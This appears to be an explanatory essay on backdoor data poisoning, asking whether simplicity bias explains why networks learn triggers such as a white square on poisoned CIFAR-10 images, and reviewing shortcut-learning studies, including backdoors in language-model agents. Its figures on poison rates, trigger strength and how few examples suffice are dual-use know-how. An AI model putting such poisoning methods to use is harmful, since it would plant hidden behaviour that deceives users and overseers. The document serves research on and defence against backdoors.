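# Backdoor Triggers as Shortcut Features: Does Simplicity Bias Explain Why Networks Learn Them?

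## Backdoor poisoning, shortcut features and the claim that joins them

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a neural network before the network goes into use. The network handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an output that the attacker chose. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this with a street-sign classifier that misclassified stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever they had a certain sticker on them. Its accuracy on signs without a sticker dropped by less than 1%, so a user who tested it on ordinary images would not have noticed the backdoor.

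Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, altering a small part of the training data and nothing else. Some also control the training procedure or edit a finished model, as *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) notes, but altering the data is often enough. It is less obvious why this works, since only a few training examples contain the trigger. A common explanation, drawn from research on spurious correlations, is that networks pick up easy cues in place of the intended ones, and that the trigger is one such cue.

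### A poisoned copy of CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images. Suppose an attacker picks 500 non-airplane training images, paints a small white square in the corner of each, and changes their labels to "airplane". The poison count is 500 and the poison rate is 1%.

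Someone else then trains a classifier on the whole set in the usual way. The training program feeds images to the network, computes a loss (a number that grows as the predictions depart from the labels) and adjusts the network's weights to lower it, over many passes, or epochs, through the data. With poison rate $\pi$, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$L = (1-\pi)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \pi\,L_{\text{poisoned}}$$

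*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) accordingly describes training on such data as two tasks at once, a clean task and a backdoor task. Here $\pi$ is 0.01, so a network that ignored the white square could still get 99% of the training labels right.

Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the network gives the attacker's label. Here, that is the share of the 9,000 non-airplane test images that the network classifies as "airplane" after the square is added. An ASR needs a baseline because even an unpoisoned network mistakes a few ships and birds for airplanes. In the two-class mathematical model in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026), the ASR before poisoning equals the classifier's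 ordinary error rate if the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes.

Published experiments come close to this example. Li and colleagues put a small grid pattern on 1% of CIFAR-10 and measured an ASR of 99.52% and a clean accuracy of 85.56%. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used only 250 poisoned images, some with a single altered pixel, to make a network misclassify close to 90% of triggered images. Its clean accuracy stayed at 92–93%, the same as a network trained on clean data.

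All of this is dirty-label poisoning, because the attacker changes labels, for example by relabeling a frog with a white square as an airplane. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker would add the square only to real airplane images and keep their labels. Someone inspecting the data would then find no wrong labels, but the network would also be less likely to rely on the square, since it can fit those images using the wings. In Li and colleagues' tests at a 1% poison rate, four dirty-label attacks reached ASRs between 97% and 99.9%, while two clean-label attacks reached 54% and 62%. The attacks also used different trigger patterns, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

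### Backgrounds that stand in for animals

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In its example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a network that detects grass will label most of them correctly, including test photographs from the same collection. The rule fails when the cow is not on grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows recognition software that identified cows on alpine pasture but missed or misnamed them on a beach.

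In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much networks rely on image backgrounds. They sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, and trained networks on the backgrounds alone. These networks classified roughly 40 to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Networks trained on whole images lost 6 to 22 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers replaced a background typical of the class with a random one.

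Xiao and colleagues also measured how often a given background makes a network assign an object from another class to the background's class, which they call an attack success rate. The most effective insect backgrounds, which nobody had planted, made one network classify up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

### The trigger as an added feature

Like the grass, the white square predicts a label in training but has nothing to do with the intended task. It misleads the network once the correlation breaks, which happens when the attacker puts the square on a new picture of a frog. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formalizes this parallel. It defines a spurious correlation as one between the target and an input feature irrelevant to the task, and a shortcut as a model's reliance on such a correlation. Some spurious correlations exist in the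 world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from how people assemble a dataset, and the survey classifies poisoning as a deliberate case of these. The attacker adds an adversarial feature $f_{\text{adv}}$ to the inputs, creating a correlation between that feature and the target label that doesn't exist in the true distribution of images.

The survey also rejects an earlier definition that limits spurious correlations to non-predictive features. It argues that a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious, as is the correlation between a trigger and its target label.

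In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data, and that no defence can separate it from natural features without some assumption about the data or the attack. In one demonstration, they pasted hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on this data shifted its predictions towards "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. They also showed that adding a tennis ball to a test photograph was enough to make a classifier predict "tennis ball", even with unaltered training data.

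Still, a planted square and a natural background differ in ways that matter for any explanation. Waterbirds is a benchmark made by pasting birds onto land or water scenes. In its training data, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The background cue is therefore present in every image and wrong for 5% of them. The white square appears in only 1% of images, all labelled "airplane", so $P(\text{airplane} \mid \text{square}) = 1$. But $P(\text{square} \mid \text{airplane}) = 500/5{,}500$, or about 9%, so the network still has to recognise most airplanes by other means. The background also helps classify ordinary test images, whereas the square does not, because clean test images do not contain it.

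Backdoors and natural shortcuts can also differ in whether the features of the real task fit the label. In most Waterbirds images, the bird and the background point to the same label, so the network can rely on either. In the running example, the picture shows a frog but the label is "airplane". The features of the real task cannot fit those 500 labels, so without the square the network would have to memorise 500 separate exceptions. Clean-label poisoning is closer to the natural case, since wings and the square both predict "airplane".

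### The claim in premises

Networks commonly fit poisoned examples before clean ones, and this is the observation to explain. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, and every time the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster; for six of the nine it was almost zero after two epochs. They concluded that the backdoor task is much the easier of the two. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) gives the reason a name, simplicity bias, and lists triggers beside texture and colour among the simplest predictive features. Spelled out, the argument runs:

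1. In the training data, the trigger predicts its label perfectly.
2. The trigger is simpler than the features that the real task requires.
3. Where simple and complex features both predict the label, training prefers the simple ones.
4. Therefore the network learns the trigger early and firmly.

Premise 1 holds by construction in the running example, provided that no ordinary photograph has a similar white corner. But it may leave nothing for the other premises to explain. Tran and colleagues explain backdoors by predictivity alone. They argue that a classifier's internal representation benefits from amplifying the trigger's signal because the trigger by itself strongly indicates the label. The most direct tests of Premise 1 are experiments that break the link between trigger and label while keeping the pattern just as simple.

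Most of the difficulty is in premise 2, because "simpler" can mean several things. The relevant evidence includes measurements of a trigger's size, contrast, position and frequency content, as well as experiments with language triggers. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) compared two triggers in language-model agents, systems that carry out tasks such as browsing the web. At a 5% poison rate, a trigger of 100 random tokens (the word fragments that such models process) reached an ASR of 8.4%, while a meaningful trigger reached 98.2%. Both predicted the attacker's output in training, so predictivity cannot explain the gap. Simplicity seems to depend on what the model can already represent.

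Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) raise a different problem in *Backdoor Learning Curves*. They trained several kinds of classifier on poisoned images and found that, at some settings, a classifier was accurate on clean images but resisted the backdoor. Strong regularisation, which penalises complicated decision functions, had this effect because the classifier needed a markedly more complex decision function to accommodate the trigger. This is compatible with premise 2 only if the premise is about the trigger pattern rather than the rule the classifier has to learn. A white square is easy to detect, but "classify by content, except when there is a white square" is a longer rule than "classify by content".

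Controlled experiments on simplicity bias are the main evidence for premise 3. The 2024 survey accepts the bias as one reason for shortcuts but adds that models sometimes take a shortcut that is no easier to learn than the intended features. Clean-label poisoning also fits the premise poorly, because the attacks are weakest there even though the square does compete with the features of an airplane, as the premise describes.

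Seddik and Seddik solved a one-neuron model exactly to find how strong a trigger must be (how large a change it must make to the input) to reach a given ASR. If the model can fit only a linear rule, cutting the poison rate a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times as strong. If it can also learn a nonlinear feature, a trigger about three times as strong is enough. The simpler model is harder to backdoor, so simplicity bias alone can hardly explain why networks learn triggers.

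The conclusion that networks learn triggers "early" and "firmly" contains two claims, and evidence for one need not support the other. The evidence for "early" comes from the loss curves and from the design in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, where a shallow branch of a network fits the trigger before a deep one does. Without intervention, the deep branch eventually memorises the backdoor too. The evidence for "firmly" includes *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, in which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that once a network has fitted a poisoned example, it seldom gets that example wrong again. In *Malice in Agentland*, further training that rewarded successful outcomes improved the agent's ordinary work but left the backdoor in place.

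### Speed of learning and final success

Studies often treat "easy to learn" as a single property, when there are two quantities to measure. Let $\mathrm{ASR}(t)$ be the attack success rate after $t$ training steps, and let training end at step $T$. The speed of learning is the number of steps until the trigger works, for instance until it succeeds on 90% of triggered test images:

$$t_{90} = \min\{\,t : \mathrm{ASR}(t) \ge 0.9\,\}$$

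The final ASR is $\mathrm{ASR}(T)$. Two triggers can both end at 100% ASR even if one took two epochs to get there and the other took forty. A trigger that ends at 60% has no $t_{90}$ unless its ASR passed 90% earlier and then fell.

The claim that a network learns the trigger early is about speed, but much of the evidence is about something else. *Malice in Agentland* describes random triggers as harder to learn based on their attack success rate after training. Seddik and Seddik solve directly for the weights that minimise the loss, so their result involves no training steps. Cinà and colleagues discuss how fast a classifier learns a backdoor, but they measure how the loss on triggered test images changes as they increase the weight on poisoned examples from zero. Khaddaj and colleagues define the "strength" of a feature as the change in a model's output when one more example with that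 feature is added to the training set. They estimated it for a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 by training 100,000 models on random halves of the data. This measures learning per example, so a trigger could score high and still take many epochs to learn.

Final ASR can be nearly the same even when a network learns the trigger at different speeds. When Li and colleagues raised the poison rate of their grid trigger from 1% to 10%, the final ASR was already near its ceiling and rose only from 99.52% to 100%, but the loss on poisoned examples fell visibly faster.

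Wu and colleagues found the opposite mismatch with the BadNets patch. In most of their runs, networks fit poisoned examples faster than clean ones, and the gap grew with stronger triggers and higher poison rates. With this patch, however, the loss on poisoned training images was no lower than on clean ones, yet the ASR on test images was far above the clean accuracy. They suspect augmentation. Randomly cropping and shifting the training images may have cut the small patch out of some of them, leaving, for example, a frog labeled "airplane" with no trigger to explain the label. Li and colleagues had switched augmentation off, which may be why their curves showed networks learning the same kind of trigger clearly earlier than the clean examples.

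## How networks choose among features that predict the label

Premise 3 is that training favors simple features over complex ones when both predict the label. Ordinary photographs are a poor test of this because nobody can list every feature in a picture of a cow or say how well each one predicts "cow". Researchers have instead built datasets with a few known features, made each one predict the label, and checked which ones a trained network uses.

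### One straight cut or four

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) treated a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes using that feature alone. Each example in their main synthetic dataset has 50 coordinates. In one coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut at zero separates them. In each of the other 49, the two classes alternate across five bands, or slabs, so separating them takes four cuts. Any one coordinate is enough for perfect accuracy.

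To find out which coordinates a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced the simple coordinate of each test example with one drawn at random from that coordinate's values across the dataset. The new values look normal but are unrelated to the label. They then restored the simple coordinate and randomised the 49 slab coordinates in the same way. Their score measures how well a network ranks positive examples above negative ones, with 1.0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance.

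Randomising the simple coordinate lowered the score to 0.5, while randomising all 49 slab coordinates left it at 1.0 and barely changed the distribution of the network's raw outputs. The network was ignoring the slabs, not just giving them less weight. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a fully connected network given 249 slab coordinates and one simple one. The slabs were not too hard to learn, since networks trained on the same number of examples used them to reach 100% accuracy when Shah and colleagues deleted the simple coordinate.

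They repeated the test with images. Each image in their MNIST-CIFAR dataset stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST on a CIFAR-10 photograph: a zero with an automobile, or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone and reached 100% accuracy, and randomising the photographs did not affect their performance. One of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when given only the photographs. The photographs were therefore slightly less useful than the digits in practice, so predictivity could explain a little of the preference here, but it cannot explain the slab result, where every coordinate predicts the label perfectly.

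In another experiment, Shah and colleagues blurred the simple coordinate so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, and paired it with seven-slab coordinates that could give 100%. The networks scored 94 to 95% on test data, and randomising the simple coordinate reduced their accuracy to chance. Their accuracy on the training data was over 98%, apparently because they had memorised most of the ambiguous examples one by one, even though they could have used the seven-slab coordinates to classify all of them.

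Shah and colleagues proved some of this for a small network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. The training data had one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and many coordinates of noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the linear coordinate exceed those on the slab coordinate by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates. The slab weights barely move from their starting values. This happens even if the gap between the classes is much narrower in the linear coordinate than in the slab coordinate.

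Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended the proof to a broad family of datasets whose features are independent of one another given the label. If exactly one feature separates the classes with a linear boundary, and training an extremely wide network converges, the final classifier depends on that feature alone, even if other features also suffice to predict the label. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, showed without requiring a linear boundary that if the initial weights are small, the neurons that matter soon cluster around a few directions, and that adding neurons does not add directions.

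In all of these experiments, unlike in a poisoned dataset, the simple feature is present in every example and is enough to predict the label, so a network loses little by ignoring everything else. The white square in the CIFAR-10 example is not enough, even for predicting only whether an image is labeled "airplane". A classifier that predicts "airplane" only when it detects the square is right on 90% of the training images, while one that never predicts "airplane" is right on 89%. The work of Shah and colleagues could still support a narrower claim about poisoned data, that training will use an easy feature to fit the examples that have it.

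### Colour, scale, shape and orientation

Cutting a line into slabs is an artificial way to make a feature complex. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) instead compared features that people would recognise. They used DSprites, a collection of images of plain shapes on a black background, with colour added. The cues always varied together in their training set. For example, every image in class 1 might show a small red square and every image in class 2 a larger green ellipse. A network could learn the labels from colour, shape, scale or orientation, and nothing in the training data favoured any of them.

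The test images mix the cues in combinations absent from training. If the network puts a red ellipse in class 1, it has used colour, and if it chooses class 2, it has used shape. For each cue, Scimeca and colleagues calculated how often the network's answer agreed with that cue over all combinations. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the other cues.

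A plain feedforward network and a vision transformer came very close to that pattern. A convolutional network, ResNet20, also relied mostly on colour but made some use of scale, then shape, then orientation. The ranking was stable over ten random initialisations, and when the researchers removed colour as a cue, scale took its place. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, though less exclusively. These rankings show how much a trained network depends on each cue, not when during training it learned each one.

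*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on training dynamics, suggests that networks may be biased towards frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and that frequent patterns in nature happen to be simple. Frequency cannot explain the ranking of cues on DSprites, because every image contains all of them. It would also be an odd explanation of backdoors, since triggers are rare.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, since no program much shorter than the record itself will reproduce it. Earlier theoretical work bounds the probability that a network with randomly chosen weights computes a particular function $f$:

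$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here $K(f)$ is the complexity of the function $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that do not depend on $f$. Each extra bit of complexity shrinks the bound by the same factor. Most weight settings that fit the training labels should therefore use a simple cue, and training is more likely to end up at one that does.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the researchers approximated it by network size. For each cue, they found the smallest version of ResNet20 that could fit the training labels with under 1% error when trained on that cue alone. It had about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape. Even 273,000 parameters were too few for orientation. Ranking the cues from fewest parameters to most gives the same order as ResNet20's preferences.

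They also tested whether simple solutions occupy a larger region of weight space. They trained a network to use one cue, shifted its weights by a random amount and trained it again. A network that began with colour returned to colour even after a large shift, while one that began with orientation drifted to colour after a much smaller shift. By this measure, though, shape occupied a larger region than scale, the reverse of their order in the preference test. The argument is also incomplete because the inequality is only an upper limit, so it makes complex functions rare but does not guarantee that any given simple one is common. Gradient descent also does not pick weights at random, and the parameter counts come from a single architecture, so they measure what is simple for a small convolutional network.

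### Predictivity against availability

Both studies mostly compare features that predict the label equally well. A planted trigger and the features of the real task rarely do, so it matters how much predictivity a network will give up for a feature that is easier to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built a model in which they could separately vary a feature's predictivity and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it.

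Their data have two hidden features, a shortcut $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. The label $y$ is either −1 or +1, and each feature follows a bell curve centred on the positive side when $y=+1$ and on the negative side when $y=-1$. The predictivity of feature $i$ is the probability that its sign matches the label:

$$\rho_i = P\big(y = \mathrm{sign}(z_i)\big)$$

The network never receives $z_s$ and $z_c$ directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

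$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length one and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ are amplifications. (This amplification plays a similar part to trigger strength.) Doubling $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut twice as large in the input but no more informative, and a classifier can cancel the change by halving a weight. The best possible classifier therefore makes the same decisions at every amplification. If a trained network's decisions shift when $\alpha_s$ goes up, the cause must be availability.

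To measure the shift, Hermann and colleagues gave each trained network 900 probe inputs that covered all combinations of the two features evenly. With $\hat{y}_i$ for the network's decision on probe $i$, coded 0 or 1, and $n$ for the number of probes, they defined

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right)$$

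Reliance is +1 for a network that goes only by the shortcut and −1 for one that goes only by the core feature. Since the shortcut does carry some information, an ideal classifier may use it too. The shortcut bias counts only the excess:

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

The researchers fixed the core feature's predictivity at 0.9. Networks relied on the shortcut when it was equally predictive but larger than the core feature. When the shortcut was large enough, they relied on it even though it was less predictive, and the bias toward the shortcut was 0.53 in the example the researchers plot. In a test where the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core feature and had a predictivity of 0.85, the bias grew as the researchers added layers. Networks with nonlinear units (ReLU or tanh) had a larger bias than networks with purely linear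 units.

Hermann and colleagues also derived the effect of nonlinearity by approximating very wide two-layer networks with a simpler model called a kernel. In a linear network, the relative size of the two features does not affect how sensitive the output is to each. In a ReLU network with equally predictive features, the output is always more sensitive to the larger one. If the features differ in both size and predictivity, sensitivity depends on the feature's size multiplied by the distance between its class averages, so enough amplification makes up for any lack of predictivity. The derivation replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a polynomial and assumes that the classes have little internal spread, but the trained networks behaved as predicted.

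Seddik and Seddik's result, that a backdoor is harder to plant in a linear model, points the same way.

Hermann and colleagues amplified a feature in images by enlarging the object that carried it. They drew a circle and a square at random positions, and the colour of each object gave the value of one feature. ResNet-18, a common image network, relied more on the circle as it grew relative to the square. At an availability ratio of four, it did so even when the circle was less predictive than the square. On Waterbirds, they held the predictivity of the bird at 0.99 and varied that of the background. The network responded to the background more than an ideal classifier would. When they cut away parts of the background or removed its colour, the network classified more birds correctly in images where the background didn't match the bird. The size of the background may be part of the reason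 it misleads networks.

### Strong features come first

These three studies examine networks after training. The clearest theory of the order in which networks learn features concerns two-layer linear networks. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) summarises it. A table of correlations between inputs and labels splits into separate components, each with a strength $s$ known as its singular value. Gradient descent from small initial weights learns the components one at a time, strongest first. Before learning each one, training stalls near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat, for a time proportional to $1/s$, so halving a component's strength doubles the stall.

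Similar stages occur in nonlinear networks, and the theory of simplicity bias now extends beyond networks with one hidden layer. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives one account for fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks, in which a solution is simple if a few hidden units can express it. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that when a deep ReLU network leaves its first saddle point by the fastest route, a single direction dominates the weights of its deeper layers.

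A component is strong in this sense if its feature is large in the input, predicts the label well and occurs often. A trigger in 1% of the training images contributes to only 1% of the average, so according to the theory of linear networks alone, the network should learn it late unless it is very large. Yet on poisoned CIFAR-10, the loss on triggered examples usually falls before the loss on clean examples, so the theory must be missing something or part of it must not apply.

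In an experiment that resembles a backdoor, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that depended on the digit, so that both the pixel and the handwriting predicted the label. They then tested the network on images in which the two indicated different digits. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the network relied only on the handwriting for much of training, and at the end still relied on it more than on the pixel. The network did not learn the pixel first, even though one pixel is surely a simpler pattern than a handwritten 7.

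The outcome depended on the training algorithm and the pixel's brightness. With Muon, a newer algorithm that strengthens all components at the same rate, the network began using the pixel earlier than with SGD and ended up relying on it more than on the handwriting. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, SGD instead produced the greater reliance on it. They conclude that gradient descent leads networks to use whichever feature is dominant, which is sometimes the one people want.

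### Four meanings of "simple"

The word "simple" covers several different properties, at least four of which matter for triggers. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) lists the definitions in use and finds no consensus among them, though he expects most of them to agree except on specially constructed data. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes the definitions as not equivalent.

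A feature may be simple in several senses. It may be linearly decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the inputs and a single cut-off are enough to read it, which is close to Shah and colleagues' definition. It may be short to describe, which Scimeca and colleagues approximate with parameter counts and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) turn into a theory of data compression in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. It may have a large amplitude, as in Hermann and colleagues' model. Or it may already be present at initialisation, so that it can be read from the network's internal activity before any training. According to Hermann and colleagues, Hermann and Lampinen found in 2020 that when two features of an image were equally predictive, networks typically came to represent the one that was easier to decode from the untrained network.

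Often all four agree. The colour of a shape on a black background is easy to decode and short to describe, and it affects every pixel of the shape. They come apart in cases like these:

- **Linear but small.** In Shah and colleagues' proof, the linear feature wins although its classes lie closer together than those of the slab, so decodability beats amplitude. In the experiment with the bright pixel, the pixel is perfectly linear and loses to the handwriting until it is bright enough, so amplitude beats decodability. When both features are linear, as in Hermann and colleagues' data, decodability has nothing to say and amplitude decides.
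- **Short but hard to decode.** Paren trained networks on parity, a rule that depends on whether the number of ones among certain hidden positions in a string is odd or even. For a 16-bit string with eight relevant positions, it takes about 14 bits to say which eight they are. The rule is short, but no single position has any correlation with the answer, and the task becomes rapidly harder as the string grows.
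- **Large but long.** The random-token trigger in *Malice in Agentland* takes up a great deal of the input, but no description much shorter than the tokens themselves will specify it. It worked far less well than the meaningful trigger. The model had already learned language before the poisoning, so "present at initialisation" may be the sense that fits best.

Whether the trigger is simpler than the features of the real task (premise 2) therefore depends on the sense of "simple". A white square in a fixed corner is short to describe, and a weighted sum of a few pixels comes close to detecting it. But a three-by-three-pixel square covers only nine of the 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 image, so it is a much smaller feature than an airplane, and only its contrast makes up for that. How easily one could read it from an untrained network depends on the architecture. If the square appeared in a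 different place in each image, it would be just as short to describe but no longer linearly decodable from the pixels.

In Paren's parity experiments, both architectures learned the short 16-bit rule perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible strings. They could have memorised the 8,000 answers instead, but a network that did so would have failed on new strings.

### A preference that can be moved

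Replacing a network's activation function can change its simplicity bias, so an explanation of backdoors cannot treat that bias as a constant. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*. The activation function turns each unit's total input into its output, and ReLU is the usual choice. They represented the function as a chain of about 50 adjustable points and searched for a good shape with two nested loops. The inner loop trained a network from scratch with the current function, and the outer loop adjusted the function to improve that network's accuracy on separate validation data.

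Teney and colleagues trained networks on a ten-class version of the images that combine digits and photographs, where both parts of each training image predicted the label. With ReLU, the network relied on the digit, and it did no better than guessing (10%) on images where only the photograph predicted the label. They then learned one activation function using validation images where only the photograph predicted the label, and another using images where only the digit did. Each function made the network rely more on the part that was predictive in its validation images, although the training images, the training procedure and the rest of the network were the same.

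They conclude that the bias comes from the match between an architecture and its data, and is not an inevitable result of SGD. But the network with the new function still did worse on photographs than one trained on data where only the photograph was informative, and with enough further training it went back to relying mainly on the digits. Choosing the validation data also required knowing which part of the image mattered, and the person training on poisoned images does not know that. For ordinary image classification, the search produced functions very close to the ones already in use, and accuracy hardly improved. So people who train image classifiers have good reason to keep the usual bias, even though others are possible.

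Other design choices also affect which features a network relies on. Paren compared Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with plain multilayer networks. The Transformers did better with features that sometimes predicted the wrong label, but were more likely to fail on features that were hard to extract. His Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so the architecture may not be the only cause. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks in successive rounds on images that combine digits and photographs, with a constraint meant to push later networks towards features that earlier ones had missed. The middle layers of networks from late rounds held substantially more information about the photographs.

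Batch size may also affect which features a network learns. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) derives a model in which gradient descent on the whole dataset favours shortcuts, while descent on small random batches favours the core feature. The derivation assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each feature. Consistent with the model, smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour in the paper's experiments on coloured digits. Adding random noise to the images increased that bias.

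In those experiments the networks learned to use colour quickly, and the shape of the digit became dominant only later. Teney and colleagues observed the opposite shift, towards the simple feature, and Tsoy and Konstantinov proved for one type of dataset that simplicity bias grows stronger late in training. The difference probably depends on whether the simple feature ever fails. Li, Gai and Zhang define a shortcut as a feature that eventually misleads and a core feature as one that is always right. Colour is a shortcut in this sense, so a network that relies on it keeps misclassifying some examples. In Teney and colleagues' images the digit always predicts the label, so a network that relies on it has no errors to correct by learning the photograph. A trigger that appears only with the attacker's label is just as reliable, so even if the network learns it late, nothing in the training data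 will make the network stop using it.

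## Why a pattern in a few training examples is learned as a rule

Simplicity bias may explain why a network uses the easier of two features when either is enough to predict the label, but it does not explain why a network learns the white square. The square is in only 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, so ignoring it would add little to the training loss.

### Three ways to handle a frog labelled "airplane"

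The features of the real task contradict the labels of the 500 poisoned images. A network in training can handle such an image in three ways. It can fail to predict the assigned label and incur the loss. It can memorise the image from details that occur nowhere else, such as the exact outline of the leaf behind the frog. Or it can use the white square, which appears in all 500 images.

Accuracy on the poisoned training images and the ASR on new images together distinguish these outcomes. Both stay low if the network doesn't fit the poisoned labels. If it memorises the poisoned images, it fits their labels but still classifies a new frog with a white square as a frog, so the ASR stays near its baseline. The ASR is high only if the network has learned the square. The strongly regularised classifiers of Cinà and colleagues, which were accurate on clean images and resisted the backdoor, showed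 the first outcome. The networks of Shah and colleagues showed the second when they memorised ambiguous examples one by one, even though a more complex feature would have classified all of them. Networks therefore don't always find a rule that fits a whole group of difficult examples.

### Counting the bits

Marty and colleagues offer a way to compare the three options. Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have the training images, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a model $p$ that predicts labels from images, and then whatever the receiver still needs to correct its predictions. The total length of this two-part code is

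$$L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the model. The second is the number of bits needed to encode the labels using the model's predictions. A label that the model predicts with certainty takes no bits, one with a predicted probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a predicted probability of 1/100 takes 6.6 bits. The second term grows with the number of examples, while the first stays fixed. A crude model therefore gives the shortest total for a small dataset, and a more complex and accurate model can replace it once the bits it saves on labels exceed the extra bits needed to describe it.

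The same accounting works for a trigger. The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from Marty and colleagues. Suppose that the rule "if there is a white square in this corner, predict airplane" adds 300 bits to the model. (Nine pixels with 24 bits of colour each come to 216 bits, and the position and the label add about 13, so 300 is a generous round figure.) Suppose also that a model without the rule gives each poisoned label a probability of 0.01. With $k$ poisoned examples, the rule shortens the total when

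$$k \log_2 \frac{1}{0.01} \approx 6.6\,k > 300$$

which holds from 46 examples on. The number of clean images does not matter, because their labels cost the same with or without the rule. On this account, the poison count decides the outcome rather than the poison rate, and experiments that vary the two separately partly agree.

Many networks train until they fit every label, so they can't leave the poisoned ones wrong. The alternative to the rule is then a list of exceptions. Identifying one image among 50,000 takes $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits, so the 300-bit rule is shorter than the list once there are at least 20 poisoned examples. For all 500 poisoned images, the list takes about 7,800 bits, compared with 300 for the rule and about 3,300 for leaving the labels wrong.

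This also helps with the objection that "classify by content, except when there is a white square" is a longer rule than "classify by content". It is longer, but much shorter than "classify by content, except for these 500 images". In this sense a trigger can be simple even if it is no easier to detect than an airplane, because it only has to be simpler than a list of the exceptions.

This calculation leaves out a good deal, and both of its starting figures are guesses. If a more confident network gave the poisoned labels a probability of 0.0001, the first threshold would fall from 46 to 23. A list of exceptions doesn't need to record their order, and leaving the order out would shorten the list and raise the second threshold from 20 to 25. The calculation also doesn't account for trigger strength, because a faint square and a bright one can have equally long descriptions. Most importantly,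 gradient descent doesn't work out the total description length of each option and choose the shortest. The calculation gives a reason to expect that the network will have learned the rule by the end of training, but it doesn't estimate how soon.

### Watermarks in the last column of pixels

To test their theory, Marty and colleagues needed a model cost for real networks, which have no obvious length in bits. They estimated it from how much data a network needs to learn a feature. They trained networks on more and more examples in which only that feature predicted the label, and added up the extra loss on new examples compared with the fully trained network:

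$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i) - \log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

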